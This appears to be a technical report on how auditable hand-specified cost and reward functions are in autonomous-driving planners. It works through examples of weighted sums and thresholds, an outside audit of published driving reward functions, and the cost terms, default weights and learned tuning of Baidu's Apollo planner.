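# How auditable hand-specified cost functions have proven in deployed autonomous driving planners

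## What a weighted cost function is and what auditing one requires

The planner is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that decides, several times a second, where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds and how fast. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed along it. They score each candidate with a formula that engineers wrote by hand, called a cost function, and the vehicle starts to drive the one with the lowest score.

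Engineers and researchers often call such planners interpretable or auditable, since a person can read the formula and see what it penalises. A neural network trained on driving data has no comparable formula. If such planners are auditable, someone should be able to say after a crash what went wrong in the planner, fix it and show that the fix works. The evidence on whether this holds on public roads is scattered across open-source code, crash investigations, recall filings and the test reports that California used to collect.

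### From sensors to steering

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw readings. Perception uses those readings to identify the type and position of objects such as cyclists and red lights. Prediction forecasts where the moving objects will go. The planner then picks a trajectory, and a control module converts it into steering and braking commands. Some systems instead use an end-to-end design, in which one learned model maps sensor data directly to driving commands.

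In the chain, the planner has no view of the road of its own. Whatever perception and prediction deliver, it treats as the state of the world, and it scores its candidates against that. The general form of the score is

$$J = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

Each $c$ is a cost term, one thing the formula penalises, typically closeness to an obstacle, delay, or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, felt by passengers as roughness). Each $w$ is a weight, the multiplier that sets how much its term counts. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which trajectory wins. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, researchers write the same kind of formula with the sign reversed and call it a reward, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

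Unlike a weighted cost, which the planner trades against other costs, a threshold is a fixed limit that switches a behaviour on or off, or bounds it. A threshold acts as a hard constraint when it rules out a trajectory, however much time or comfort that trajectory would gain. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen textbook planners that show both mechanisms. One of the path searches blocks every grid cell within half a car's width of a stationary obstacle. One of the speed planners discards every arc on which the car could no longer stop in time, then weighs the remaining arcs by heading, distance to obstacles and speed.

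The line between a weight and a constraint can blur. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, give a cost function with terms for drifting from the reference path, missing the target speed, steering sharply and accelerating hard, plus a risk term built from the estimated probability $P$ of a collision:

$$C_{\text{risk}} = w_{\text{soft}}\,P + w_{\text{hard}}\,\mathbf{1}[P > 0.05]$$

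The soft part grows smoothly with the risk, and engineters can tune its weight. The hard part is zero until the probability passes 0.05, and then adds a very large fixed penalty. A trajectory above the limit stays on the list, so the planner can still rank the candidates when all of them are dangerous. A planner that has deleted all its options needs a separate fallback.

### Passing a parked car

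Suppose a parked car blocks part of the lane on a narrow street. The planner can either squeeze past now or wait for oncoming traffic to clear and then go round with plenty of room. Its cost function measures delay in seconds, and closeness and jerk on scales the engineers chose. Delay and jerk each have a weight of 1.

| | Closeness | Delay | Jerk | $J$ at closeness weight 10 | $J$ at closeness weight 20 |
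|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The car passes at a closeness weight of 10 and waits at 20. The choice flips at a weight of 16.25, where the cost of passing, $0.4w + 0.5$, equals the cost of waiting, 7. An engineer who thinks the car passes too readily can calculate by hand how much to raise the weight, which is most of the method's appeal.

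If the perception system mismeasures the gap and outputs a closeness of 0.2, the cost of passing at a weight of 20 is again 4.5, and the car goes. Nothing is wrong with the weight, and inspecting the formula won't reveal the error. Engineers could compensate by raising the weight past the new flip point of 32.5, but the car would then also hang back from obstacles it had measured correctly and could safely pass.

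The planner could also discard any trajectory with a closeness above 0.3. With the correct reading of 0.4, this rule removes the passing trajectory before scoring, so the car waits regardless of the weights. With the faulty reading of 0.2, the rule has no effect. If the threshold is far too low, such as 0.05, the car may wait indefinitely behind an abandoned vehicle.

A bad decision can come from the weights and terms, the inputs, or a threshold, and faults in deployed vehicles occur in the same three places. When a weight is wrong, the car makes a poor choice in a scene it perceived correctly. A wrong input leads to a choice that is sensible for the scene the inputs describe, but that scene isn't the real one. If a threshold is wrong, the log may contain no score for the option the car should have taken.

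### The argument for auditability

Research papers mostly mention the interpretability of rule-based planners in passing. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) credits them with strong interpretability but says that hand-written logic scales poorly to complex scenes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) also lists interpretability as an advantage, often together with safety guarantees. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) is more specific about what can be inspected. For each decision, a rule-based planner produces the constraints in force, the candidates it considered, the safety checks it ran and the components of each score. These are all part of the computation that selected the trajectory, so they are the reasons for the choice, while an explanation written afterwards might not be. With a log of them, an engineer can recompute every $J$, find the term that decided the outcome, change it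 and replay the scene.

The fullest statement comes from Aurora, a company that builds driverless trucks. In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) considers a truck that fails to move off at a green light. Engineers can check in turn whether the system failed to detect the signal, misread its colour, wrongly expected another driver to run a red light, or got all of this right but made a bad decision. They can then correct the faulty step and validate the correction. With an undifferentiated end-to-end network, Bagnell argues, they can only find more training data, retrain and hope the fault disappears. Checking the parts separately also takes exponentially less data than checking the whole, because engineers can test whether the system reads traffic lights correctly without trying every combination of surrounding vehicles.

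Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, extends the argument to people outside the company. Aurora writes hard rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, into the system as invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Urmson says this makes it possible to verify the system and explain it to regulators. In both posts, however, a company is describing its own product, and the green-light example is hypothetical. Neither post documents a real fault that engineers found and repaired this way.

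### What a weight means

One doubt about the argument is that a weight means very little by itself. If delay in the parked-car example is measured in minutes, the six-second wait scores 0.1, the total cost of waiting is 1.1, and the car waits even at a closeness weight of 10. The flip point drops from 16.25 to 1.5, although nobody's views on safety or punctuality have changed. Weights of 10 for closeness and 1 for delay therefore don't mean that safety counts ten times as much as time.

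Analysts outside robotics know this problem well. The British government's guidance on scoring policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns that a unit on one scale need not equal a unit on another, and that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. For example, safety is important when buying a family car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does not help the buyer choose between them. In the guidance's numerical example, changing the weights on four criteria from 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent is enough to swap the top two options, whose scores go from 85 and 78.5 to 82.5 and 83.

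The recommended fix is to set each weight by how much the available options differ on that criterion and how much the difference matters. A committee can do this for a single decision, but a planner compares a new set of options many times a second. It usually keeps the same weights throughout, even though weights that suit one street may not suit another.

Engineers have partial remedies. *Tunable Trajectory Planner Using G3 Curves* (2021) divides each weight by the cost its term reaches when the planner optimises for that term alone, so that equal weights give equal contributions. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use whole-number weights from 1 to 10 and convert them with constants that an expert sets. This makes the weights easier to read, but the expert still has to make a judgement about units when setting the constants.

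Scaling also does not stop the terms from interacting. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) describes an attempt to trace how individual weights affected a planner's behaviour. No pattern emerged for the cost of curvature, which all the weights seemed to affect at once, with none dominating. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports that overlapping terms can make tuning unstable in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

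Engineers find weights largely by trying them. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say that weights are usually tuned offline through tests and then stay fixed on the road. Look used random search to pick the weights and clearance margins that did best on 120 recorded training scenes, then used them unchanged in a photorealistic simulator called HUGSIM. There, one of the four methods for choosing speed barely accelerated from its starting pace and completed little of the route. All its weights could be read beforehand, but their effect in new surroundings became clear only in simulation. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one driving objective serves the people affected better than another. They report from experience that designers tend to watch the resulting behaviour and reflect on what in the formula might have caused it.

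### Learned parts around and inside the formula

The other doubt is that the numbers entering a readable, hand-written formula come from components that nobody can read in the same way. Perception relies mostly on deep neural networks, and prediction often on machine learning. Bagnell concedes in a footnote that a person may be able to say "I thought the light was red" without offering any real insight into why, and that engineers should not expect to look arbitrarily deep into a statistical model. An audit of the parked-car decision could establish that perception reported 0.2 where the truth was 0.4, but it might not be able to determine why.

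The cost formula itself can also be learned. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora's planner proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them and follows the best. It leaves out manoeuvres that a truck physically cannot perform, and the ranking step enforces some fixed rules, for instance that the truck must not avoid one collision by causing another. But Aurora learns most of the ranking from recordings of expert drivers, by looking for the cost function that makes their recorded driving most probable. So the company that makes the most detailed case for transparency does not rely mainly on hand-set weights. Its argument supports a system divided into parts whose outputs people can check. That claim is weaker and more defensible than the claim that people can tell how the truck will drive by reading the weights.

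Letting data set the weights makes the car drive better. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) found that learned weights reduced both the planning error and the failure rate in simulation compared with hand-tuned ones. The paper also cautions that the learned values may not reflect human drivers' actual priorities and do not suit other systems. This kind of cost function still has named terms and visible weights, but the weights no longer reflect anyone's decision about what should matter.

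Planners still use hand-written rules. According to *Mosaic* (2026), planners that combine learned and rule-based parts are currently the most effective class on nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark. An auditor of a modern vehicle should therefore expect to find both learned and rule-based parts.

### Four audit questions

"Auditable" can mean several things, and a planner may satisfy one meaning while failing another. Four questions separate them.

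1. Can engineers locate the fault? They need to say whether a weight, an input or a threshold produced the bad decision. This can be hard even in a laboratory. Look took UniAD, an end-to-end model with readable intermediate outputs, and examined 182 simulated runs in which its learned planner hit a car. Look then replaced only the planner with a hand-written one, leaving perception untouched. In 31 runs the replacement completed the route, which puts the blame on the original planner. In another 131 both planners hit a car, and Look could not tell whether perception or planning was at fault. Separating them would have required further runs with the simulator's true object positions.

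2. Could anyone have foreseen it? A fault is foreseeable in the relevant sense if a careful reader of the formula, or a test that engineers could reasonably have run, would have exposed it before the crash. The flip point at 16.25 is foreseeable to anyone who thinks of that street. Thinking of the street is the difficult part.

3. Did the repair hold? Raising the closeness weight from 10 to 20 stops the car from squeezing past the parked car. It also changes decisions elsewhere. A bin lorry that scores 0.35 for closeness, with everything else equal, used to cost 4 to pass and now costs 7.5, so the car waits behind that too, whether or not anyone wanted it to. A repair holds if the original failure stays away and no new one takes its place.

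4. Can an outsider check all this? The procedure that Bagnell describes runs inside the company, on the company's logs. A regulator or researcher who wants to repeat it needs the formula, the settings in use that day and the inputs the planner received.

### What the public records can show

Anyone can read the terms, weights and thresholds in the source repositories of projects such as Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, and follow later changes to them. The repositories do not show which version or settings a particular commercial vehicle was running.

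According to *The Investigative Process* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, crash investigators gather facts at the scene, can ask the manufacturer for more information, and work toward a finding of probable cause. These investigations can reveal what the software registered and decided before an impact, but the final report or brief typically takes 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *Highway Accident* page.

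Part 573 reports are the defect reports that manufacturers must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires each report to describe the defect, the events that led to the determination and the remedy. It does not require code or parameter values, so the reader gets the company's own account of what was wrong.

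Disengagement reports list the times the system or the human driver switched off a test vehicle's automated mode. California's former rule, as printed in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, required a description of the causes that "a non-technical person can understand". The reports cover only testing, because operations under deployment permits were exempt, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV has since dropped the reports for lack of "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

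Any of these records may leave out the weighted sum. Companies that run commercial vehicles seldom publish their planners, and even Aurora's posts describe a ranking step without listing its terms or weights. The public often learns about only a hand-written rule, a time limit or a single misjudged score, and not the rest of the planner. Such a case is good evidence on whether people can find and repair a fault in hand-written driving logic. It is weaker evidence about cost functions, because the failure may not have involved trading one weighted term against another, which is the characteristic difficulty of a cost function.

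## What an outside audit of published driving objectives found

Researchers publish their driving objectives more often than companies do, so the clearest audit based on the formulas alone is of research papers. Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, 10 of them in depth. Researchers used these functions to train experimental software, and none came from a deployed planner.

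The results still bear on planners because a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. The main difference is that a planner's cost function scores the next few seconds, while a reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to maximise the reward summed over a whole trip. The 19 papers include every one the auditors found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected autonomous-driving venues, so they were not chosen for being weak.

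### Crashing against staying parked

People find it hard to score a car trip, but they can often say at once which of two trips is better. In the preference test, an auditor therefore picks two trips that everyone would rank the same way, adds up the reward for each, and checks whether the better trip gets the higher total. Knox and colleagues compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The test takes only arithmetic, so the auditor doesn't have to run the software.

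In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a simple example. A car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point if it crashes. A trip that makes all four steps and ends in a crash scores 3, while staying parked scores 0, so the formula ranks the crash higher.

Nine of the 10 functions allowed the comparison (in the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible). Seven of the nine scored the crash above staying parked. One of the seven belonged to a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to real-world safety standards. Without it the count is six of eight. These are their totals for five of the functions:

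| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, a simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The figure of −2,342 corrects the −515.71 that Knox and colleagues print. Their stated formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the result they report. An outsider can catch the error because the paper includes the whole calculation.

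The formulas also show why the crash scores higher. In the roundabout function, a collision subtracts 10 points, but a car moving at the speed with the highest reward gains 5 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the loss in a fifth of a second. In the CARLA function, each metre of progress adds 1 point, while total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002.

Arriving safely has the highest score in every row, so software that drives perfectly on a clear road would still arrive. The faulty ranking matters when safe arrival isn't possible. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a stationary obstacle blocking the way. The penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a collision, and driving into the obstacle then scores better. In the roundabout function, standing still for ten seconds carries the same penalty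 as a crash.

### How many crashes a formula tolerates

Ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a low bar. In practice a car that sets off will probably arrive and might crash, and the formula implies how large that risk may be before staying parked scores better. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the probability of arriving safely. The indifference point is the value of $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same:

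$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

A probability is hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. At the indifference point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds another half:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

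Suppose a safe arrival scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, and trips are 10 km long. If $p$ is the probability of a safe arrival, driving and staying parked score equally when $10p - 90(1-p) = 0$, so $p = 0.9$. At that rate, the car completes nine trips for each crash, which makes 90 km, and covers another 5 km on the trip that fails. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked for any car that averages more than 95 km between crashes, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for arriving.

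The size of any weight, including the crash penalty, means little until someone compares it with what the car earns per kilometre. For a formula to tolerate only one crash per million kilometres, the crash penalty must offset the roughly one million points earned over about 100,000 safe trips. Most of the nine functions had a flat crash penalty of between 1 and 100 points.

Both functions that passed the preference test did badly here. The junction function has an indifference point of 0.835, which for trips of about 20 metres implies an acceptable rate of one collision every 0.11 km. The crowd function was the strictest of all, with an indifference point of 0.962 and an acceptable rate of one collision every 1.02 km.

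Knox and colleagues compared the nine functions with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. They estimated the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. Even under the strictest function, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as that drunk teenager would be acceptable.

These figures are rough because the authors had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and police reports miss many minor collisions. They list their assumptions and invite readers to try others, but a 2,000-fold gap would still be large even if the estimates were well off. They also added up all rewards at full value, whereas nearly all the papers trained their software with discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. The audit therefore tests the stated objective, which can differ from what the algorithm maximised.

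### The defence of low crash penalties

Keeping the crash penalty low has a practical purpose. Software that learns by trial and error crashes a lot at first. If the penalty is very large, the algorithm may correctly learn that its driving isn't yet safe enough, and then never move.

Knox and colleagues answer that a lenient penalty would have to rise as the software's driving improved, but the definition of the task shouldn't change with the software's skill. They recommend fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it gradually to the true value. Starting from software that already drives reasonably well would also help. They left it to later research to show that this works.

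*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) has since shown that learning can succeed with a much simpler objective. Its reward is essentially the share of the route completed, and an infraction either ends the attempt or multiplies the reward by a factor below one. On a CARLA benchmark, the resulting software beat methods with more complicated rewards by a wide margin. This doesn't settle the argument about crash penalties, though. Reducing a positive reward this way can't make it negative, and a parked car gets zero for route completion. Unless another term penalises the crash, a car that crashes halfway could still outscore one that stays parked.

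A hand-written planner doesn't have to learn by crashing, so the defence doesn't cover it.

### Where the weights came from

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained the software, watched how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Trial and error is also used outside driving research. Knox reports that 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward function this way.

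Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car circling forever to collect progress points, and suspect that this kind of trial-and-error tuning had removed them. But it only corrects problems that the designers notice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that it also overfits, so a reward function tuned with one learning set-up can be a poor choice for another.

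Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge how good each single step is, although the algorithm maximises the total. The roundabout function looks like an example. Over half a trip, good driving earns 5 points 125 times, or 625 points in total, which far outweighs the 10-point penalty for a crash, even though that penalty seems about right beside a single 5-point reward.

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, in addition to the outcomes that people care about. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. One paper's penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the papers examined in depth, eight used shaping, and none of those stated its true objective separately, so a reader can't tell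 which terms in the formula are goals and which are hints.

One proposal is to express every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. A regulator could then at least dispute a specific number. Some of the values already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that used such an objective.

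### What an outsider needs for the test

The audit's arithmetic is simple, but it requires the complete reward formula and several related settings. One is the length of a time step, because halving it doubles what a car earns from per-step rewards but doesn't change the crash penalty. The auditor must also know what ends a trip, how long a car can sit still before the trip times out, and whether the software discounts later rewards.

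Nine of the 10 papers left out some of this information, and Knox and colleagues completed the specifications by writing to the authors. But the first author of the highway paper did not know how long a time step lasted in simulated time, so Knox and colleagues assumed a common default of 30 steps per second. These authors were willing to help, and a company under investigation has less reason to be.

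A setting outside the formula can also override what the formula appears to specify. Knox warns about clipping, where the training software limits each reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a crash penalty of a million counts as a penalty of only 1.

An auditor would need a planner's thresholds as well as its weights. If the planner discards every trajectory that hits something, it passes the preference test whatever its weights are, provided that perception has detected the obstacle. Crashes beyond the planning horizon of a few seconds don't affect the score.

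### Later objectives and deployed planners

Knox and colleagues excluded the cost functions of conventional planners from their study, and nobody appears to have since published results from applying their test to a deployed planner. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. They consider the checks hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving, especially the check for whether a formula unintentionally encourages bad behaviour. They also say that the weaknesses they found in reward functions extend to the objective functions of modular systems, which have a separate planner.

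*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by replacing the pass-or-fail result with a score from −1 to 1 for how closely a formula's ranking of trips matches a person's. In a study, 11 practitioners picked working reward functions 41 per cent more often when they had the score, though the task was a toy problem unrelated to driving. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the work with a program that searches a model of the vehicle and its reward for violations of stated rules, such as that no reward may rise once the situation is unsafe. The program gives the designers counterexamples before training starts.

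Newer driving objectives still contain hand-set penalties. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the safety term is commonly just a penalty at the moment of collision, so a near miss incurs no penalty. *CRAFT* (2026) penalizes faster first impacts more heavily, and separately penalizes leaving the route or entering the opposite lane.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car scores 0, so on these terms alone driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car completes more than two trips for every five collisions with vehicles, or more than three for every five with pedestrians or cyclists. The reward also has terms for speed and progress, and a safety mechanism outside it could change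 the car's behaviour, so this calculation isn't enough to judge the whole system, but it shows how quickly an outsider can question a published weight. Among industrial systems, Baidu's Apollo is an obvious candidate for the same audit.

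## Baidu Apollo: published cost terms and how the weights are tuned

Baidu, the Chinese search company, publishes much of its Apollo self-driving software as open source. Anyone can therefore read the cost functions in it, but it is less clear whether Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, uses them.

In 2018, Baidu's public planner code was close to what its cars ran. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) reports that Baidu had used the planner on dozens of its vehicles since September 2017, tested it over about 68,000 km of urban driving, and put the algorithm in the public repository. There is less evidence for later versions. In Apollo's *Releases*, Baidu warns that the models and methods in versions 6.0 to 9.0 are for research only, and discourages commercial use. According to Apollo's *Release 11.0*, that version is meant for package delivery, street sweeping, security patrols and campus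 shuttles. Baidu doesn't state in these notes what software its robotaxis run.

The public code also gained a learned model for planning trajectories in version 6.0, and Gopal (2024) reports that Baidu's driving foundation model enhances core algorithm modules in version 10.0. The published formulas are therefore good evidence of how engineers wrote and tuned a planner that drove on real streets in 2018, but weak evidence of what a Baidu robotaxi optimises today.

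### The first speed optimiser

Apollo chooses a path first and then a speed along it. For the second step, Apollo's *QP-Spline-ST-Speed Optimizer* describes a graph with time on one axis and distance along the path on the other. Other road users block out regions of this graph, and the planner looks for a smooth curve that avoids them. It builds the curve from polynomials and adjusts their coefficients to minimise a cost. With $s$ for the distance travelled, the cost is, in simplified notation:

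$$J = \int \left(w_1\dot s^2 + w_2\ddot s^2 + w_3\dddot s^2\right)dt + \sum (s - s_{\text{cruise}})^2 + \sum (s - s_{\text{follow}})^2$$

The integral is the smoothness cost. Its three terms are the squares of speed, acceleration and jerk, so $w_1$ penalises speed, and if smoothness were the only cost, the car would minimise it by standing still. The first sum counters this by penalising the car's distance from where it would be if it cruised at its target speed. The second sum penalises its distance from where it would be if it followed the vehicle in front.

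The documentation gives neither sum a weight, so each effectively has a weight of 1. Suppose that at some moment the cruising profile puts the car 60 metres along the path and the following profile puts it at 40. Ignoring smoothness, the total of the two sums is lowest at 50 metres, which is 10 metres closer to the vehicle ahead than the following profile would put the car. The number of sample points also affects the balance, and someone looking only for weights would miss it. If the software compares the car with the cruising profile at twice as many points, cruising counts double and the compromise moves to about 53 metres.

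The planner treats obstacles as constraints, which it checks at evenly spaced points, rather than including a term for collisions in the formula. A curve that runs through a known obstacle gets no score, so the preference test that Knox and colleagues applied to research papers would have nothing to compare here. Other constraints keep the car within speed limits, stop it from reversing, and make the curve start from the car's actual position, speed and acceleration.

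However, the documentation is not a safe substitute for the code, because an auditor using it alone would have to guess which lines are correct. As printed, the constraint for the lower boundary requires the car's position to be below that boundary, and the text derives the boundary from the width of the road, which belongs to path planning. Both look like mistakes, since a planner that followed them would hardly work.

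### The newer optimiser and its default weights

Later versions of Apollo drop the polynomials and choose a position, speed and acceleration for each of a series of equal time steps. *Planning Piecewise Jerk Nonlinear Speed Optimizer Introduction* names three aims (completing the task, safety and comfort) and describes limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. A Chinese developer's guide to the code, *Planning-Apollo速度决策规划* ("Apollo speed decisions and planning"), writes out the cost. These are its main terms, with default weights from a published Apollo configuration file:

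| What the term penalises | Weight |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2 |
| Jerk | 3 |
| Difference from the reference speed | 5 |
| Distance from the reference position | 100 |
| Sideways acceleration in bends | 1,000 |
| Crossing a soft limit on position | 1,000,000 |

The last weight sets a very large penalty, which the engineers used in place of a hard constraint, so the planner can still cross the limit when it has almost no alternative.

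Closeness to other vehicles still has no cost term of its own. Earlier steps turn obstacles into limits on where the car may be at each moment. Path planning works the same way. In the version 6.0 documentation, *分段加加速度路径优化* ("piecewise-jerk path optimisation"), the optimiser receives its boundaries from a step that has already accounted for obstacles.

The planner uses the weighted sum late in a long chain of steps. *【Apollo学习笔记】*, one developer's study notes on the planner, covers the nonlinear speed optimiser in its 13th instalment. Earlier steps decide whether to change lanes or borrow the neighbouring one, set the edges of the path, choose the path, apply the stopping rules and set limits on speed. If one of them rules out the right manoeuvre, changing the weights in the table cannot restore it.

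### Why the weights don't show how the car will drive

The terms in the table have different units, so their weights can't be read directly as a ranking of Apollo's priorities. At a single time step, being one metre from the reference position adds 100 to the cost. Acceleration adds $2a^2$, so it must reach about 7 m/s², close to emergency braking, to add as much. The optimiser therefore stays close to the reference position. An earlier stage sets that position using dynamic programming, which finds the lowest-cost route through a grid by building it up from shorter ones. If the car hangs back for no obvious reason, the cause may lie in that search, and the table would not show it.

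The terms also interfere with each other. An engineer who wants the car to stay closer to its target speed might double the weight of 5 and see little change, because the position term still ties the car to a reference with its own built-in speed.

Apollo's path optimiser has more striking numbers. It penalises the car's sideways offset from a reference line, and the first, second and third derivatives of that offset along the road, which measure how sharply the path angles, bends and changes its bend. The defaults differ depending on whether the car is changing lanes:

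| | Offset | First derivative | Second derivative | Third derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Lane change | 1 | 5 | 800 | 30,000 |

The third derivative has the largest weight, 50,000, but it can add much less to the cost than the lateral offset, which has a weight of only 1. If a car moves 3.5 metres sideways over 50 metres of road along a standard smooth curve, the third derivative never exceeds about 0.0017, so its weighted square is at most about 0.14. An offset of 3.5 metres adds 12.25.

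The planner also doesn't always use the weight as written in the configuration file, which an auditor who had only that file would miss. The code multiplies the weight on the first derivative by the square of the car's speed in metres per second or by 5, whichever is larger. The 20 in the table becomes 100 when the car is crawling and 2,000 at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

Apollo also has a lattice planner with its own weights. *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* ("lattice planner algorithm weights"), a blog copy of the settings, gives progress along the road a weight of 10 and collision cost a weight of 5. Here too the ratio is weak evidence of priorities. If another step discards colliding candidates, the collision weight only ranks the rest.

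Because Apollo plans path and speed separately, it also has no single cost sum that covers some of the most important trade-offs. When a parked car is in the lane, choosing between squeezing past and waiting involves closeness, delay and jerk together, but in Apollo the path stage sets how much room to leave and the speed stage sets when to go. *DL-IAPS and PJSO* (2020) describes the same split in Apollo's planner for open spaces, where a first module also filters out some of the perception and map data, including anything too far away, so the objects it removes never affect the cost.

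Settings also vary by situation. Lane following has its own configuration file, and version 5.0 introduced separate planning scenarios for junctions, pulling over and valet parking. In version 9.0, Baidu divided the parameters into global and local ones. Anyone who wants to know which cost weights applied at a given moment must first find out which scenario was active.

A log is more useful to an auditor than the planner's settings. According to Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*, the planner outputs its decisions and debugging data with each trajectory. But a log covers only one moment on one street, and predicting how the planner will behave on the next street with the same weights still requires a test.

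### How Baidu automated the tuning

Baidu's engineers found the weights hard to manage. In 2018, *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* called tuning by experts "increasingly intractable", although the planner paper from the same year described the framework as easy to tune.

The delay came mostly from testing. Engineers needed thousands of driving scenarios or more, in simulation and on the road, to judge a single set of parameters. They usually tuned for simple situations first, then for harder ones. When the car drove badly in a new situation, they had to adjust the weights again or add parameters, and each change required another round of tests.

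Baidu's alternative was to fit the formula to human driving, as Aurora does. Most versions of this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, are slow because they must compute the best possible driving under each trial formula before they can improve it. Baidu's version, rank-based conditional inverse reinforcement learning, skips that step. It takes a moment from a recorded drive, generates random trajectories from the same starting point, and scores them alongside the human's trajectory. It then adjusts the parameters so that the human's trajectory ranks higher. This assumes that human driving, though imperfect, is usually close to the best possible in a scene.

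"Conditional" means that the software compares trajectories only within the same scene. Suppose a good human driver scores 3 in heavy traffic and random trajectories score 1, while on an empty road the scores are 9 for the human and 7 for the random trajectories. The human scores higher in both scenes, so the objective needs no correction. If the software pooled the scenes, it would also compare the random trajectories' 7 on the empty road with the human's 3 in traffic, and might distort the objective to reverse that ranking.

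The engineers started with more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and removed the moments without obstacles or changes of speed. That left 718 million frames, for which the software generated 2.8 billion random comparisons. They applied the method to speed planning and tested it on more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each. Their baseline was a network that learned to tell human trajectories from random ones without pairing trajectories from the same scene.

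Both versions avoided collisions in every case, so the test showed no difference in safety. The matched version was smoother, keeping forward jerk within limits 97.77 per cent of the time, against 71.20 per cent for the other, and forward acceleration 99.33 per cent of the time, against 86.80 per cent. Sideways motion was almost identical. Baidu also drove more than 25,000 miles on the road with the tuned objective between April and July 2018 and reported good performance, but gave no details.

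The paper shows that one way of learning the objective beat another. It doesn't compare the learned weights with weights engineers set by hand, so it doesn't show how much driving quality Baidu gained by giving up manual tuning.

Because a readable cost formula was hard to tune, Baidu adopted one that people can't read. The tuning method would work with an ordinary weighted sum, but the engineers used a small neural network with 21 inputs and 15 hidden nodes, which has 315 connections between those two layers alone. The inputs have familiar names, such as jerk and distance to the closest obstacle, but no input has a single weight that shows how much it counts, because its effect depends on the others.

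### Learning the weights and keeping the terms

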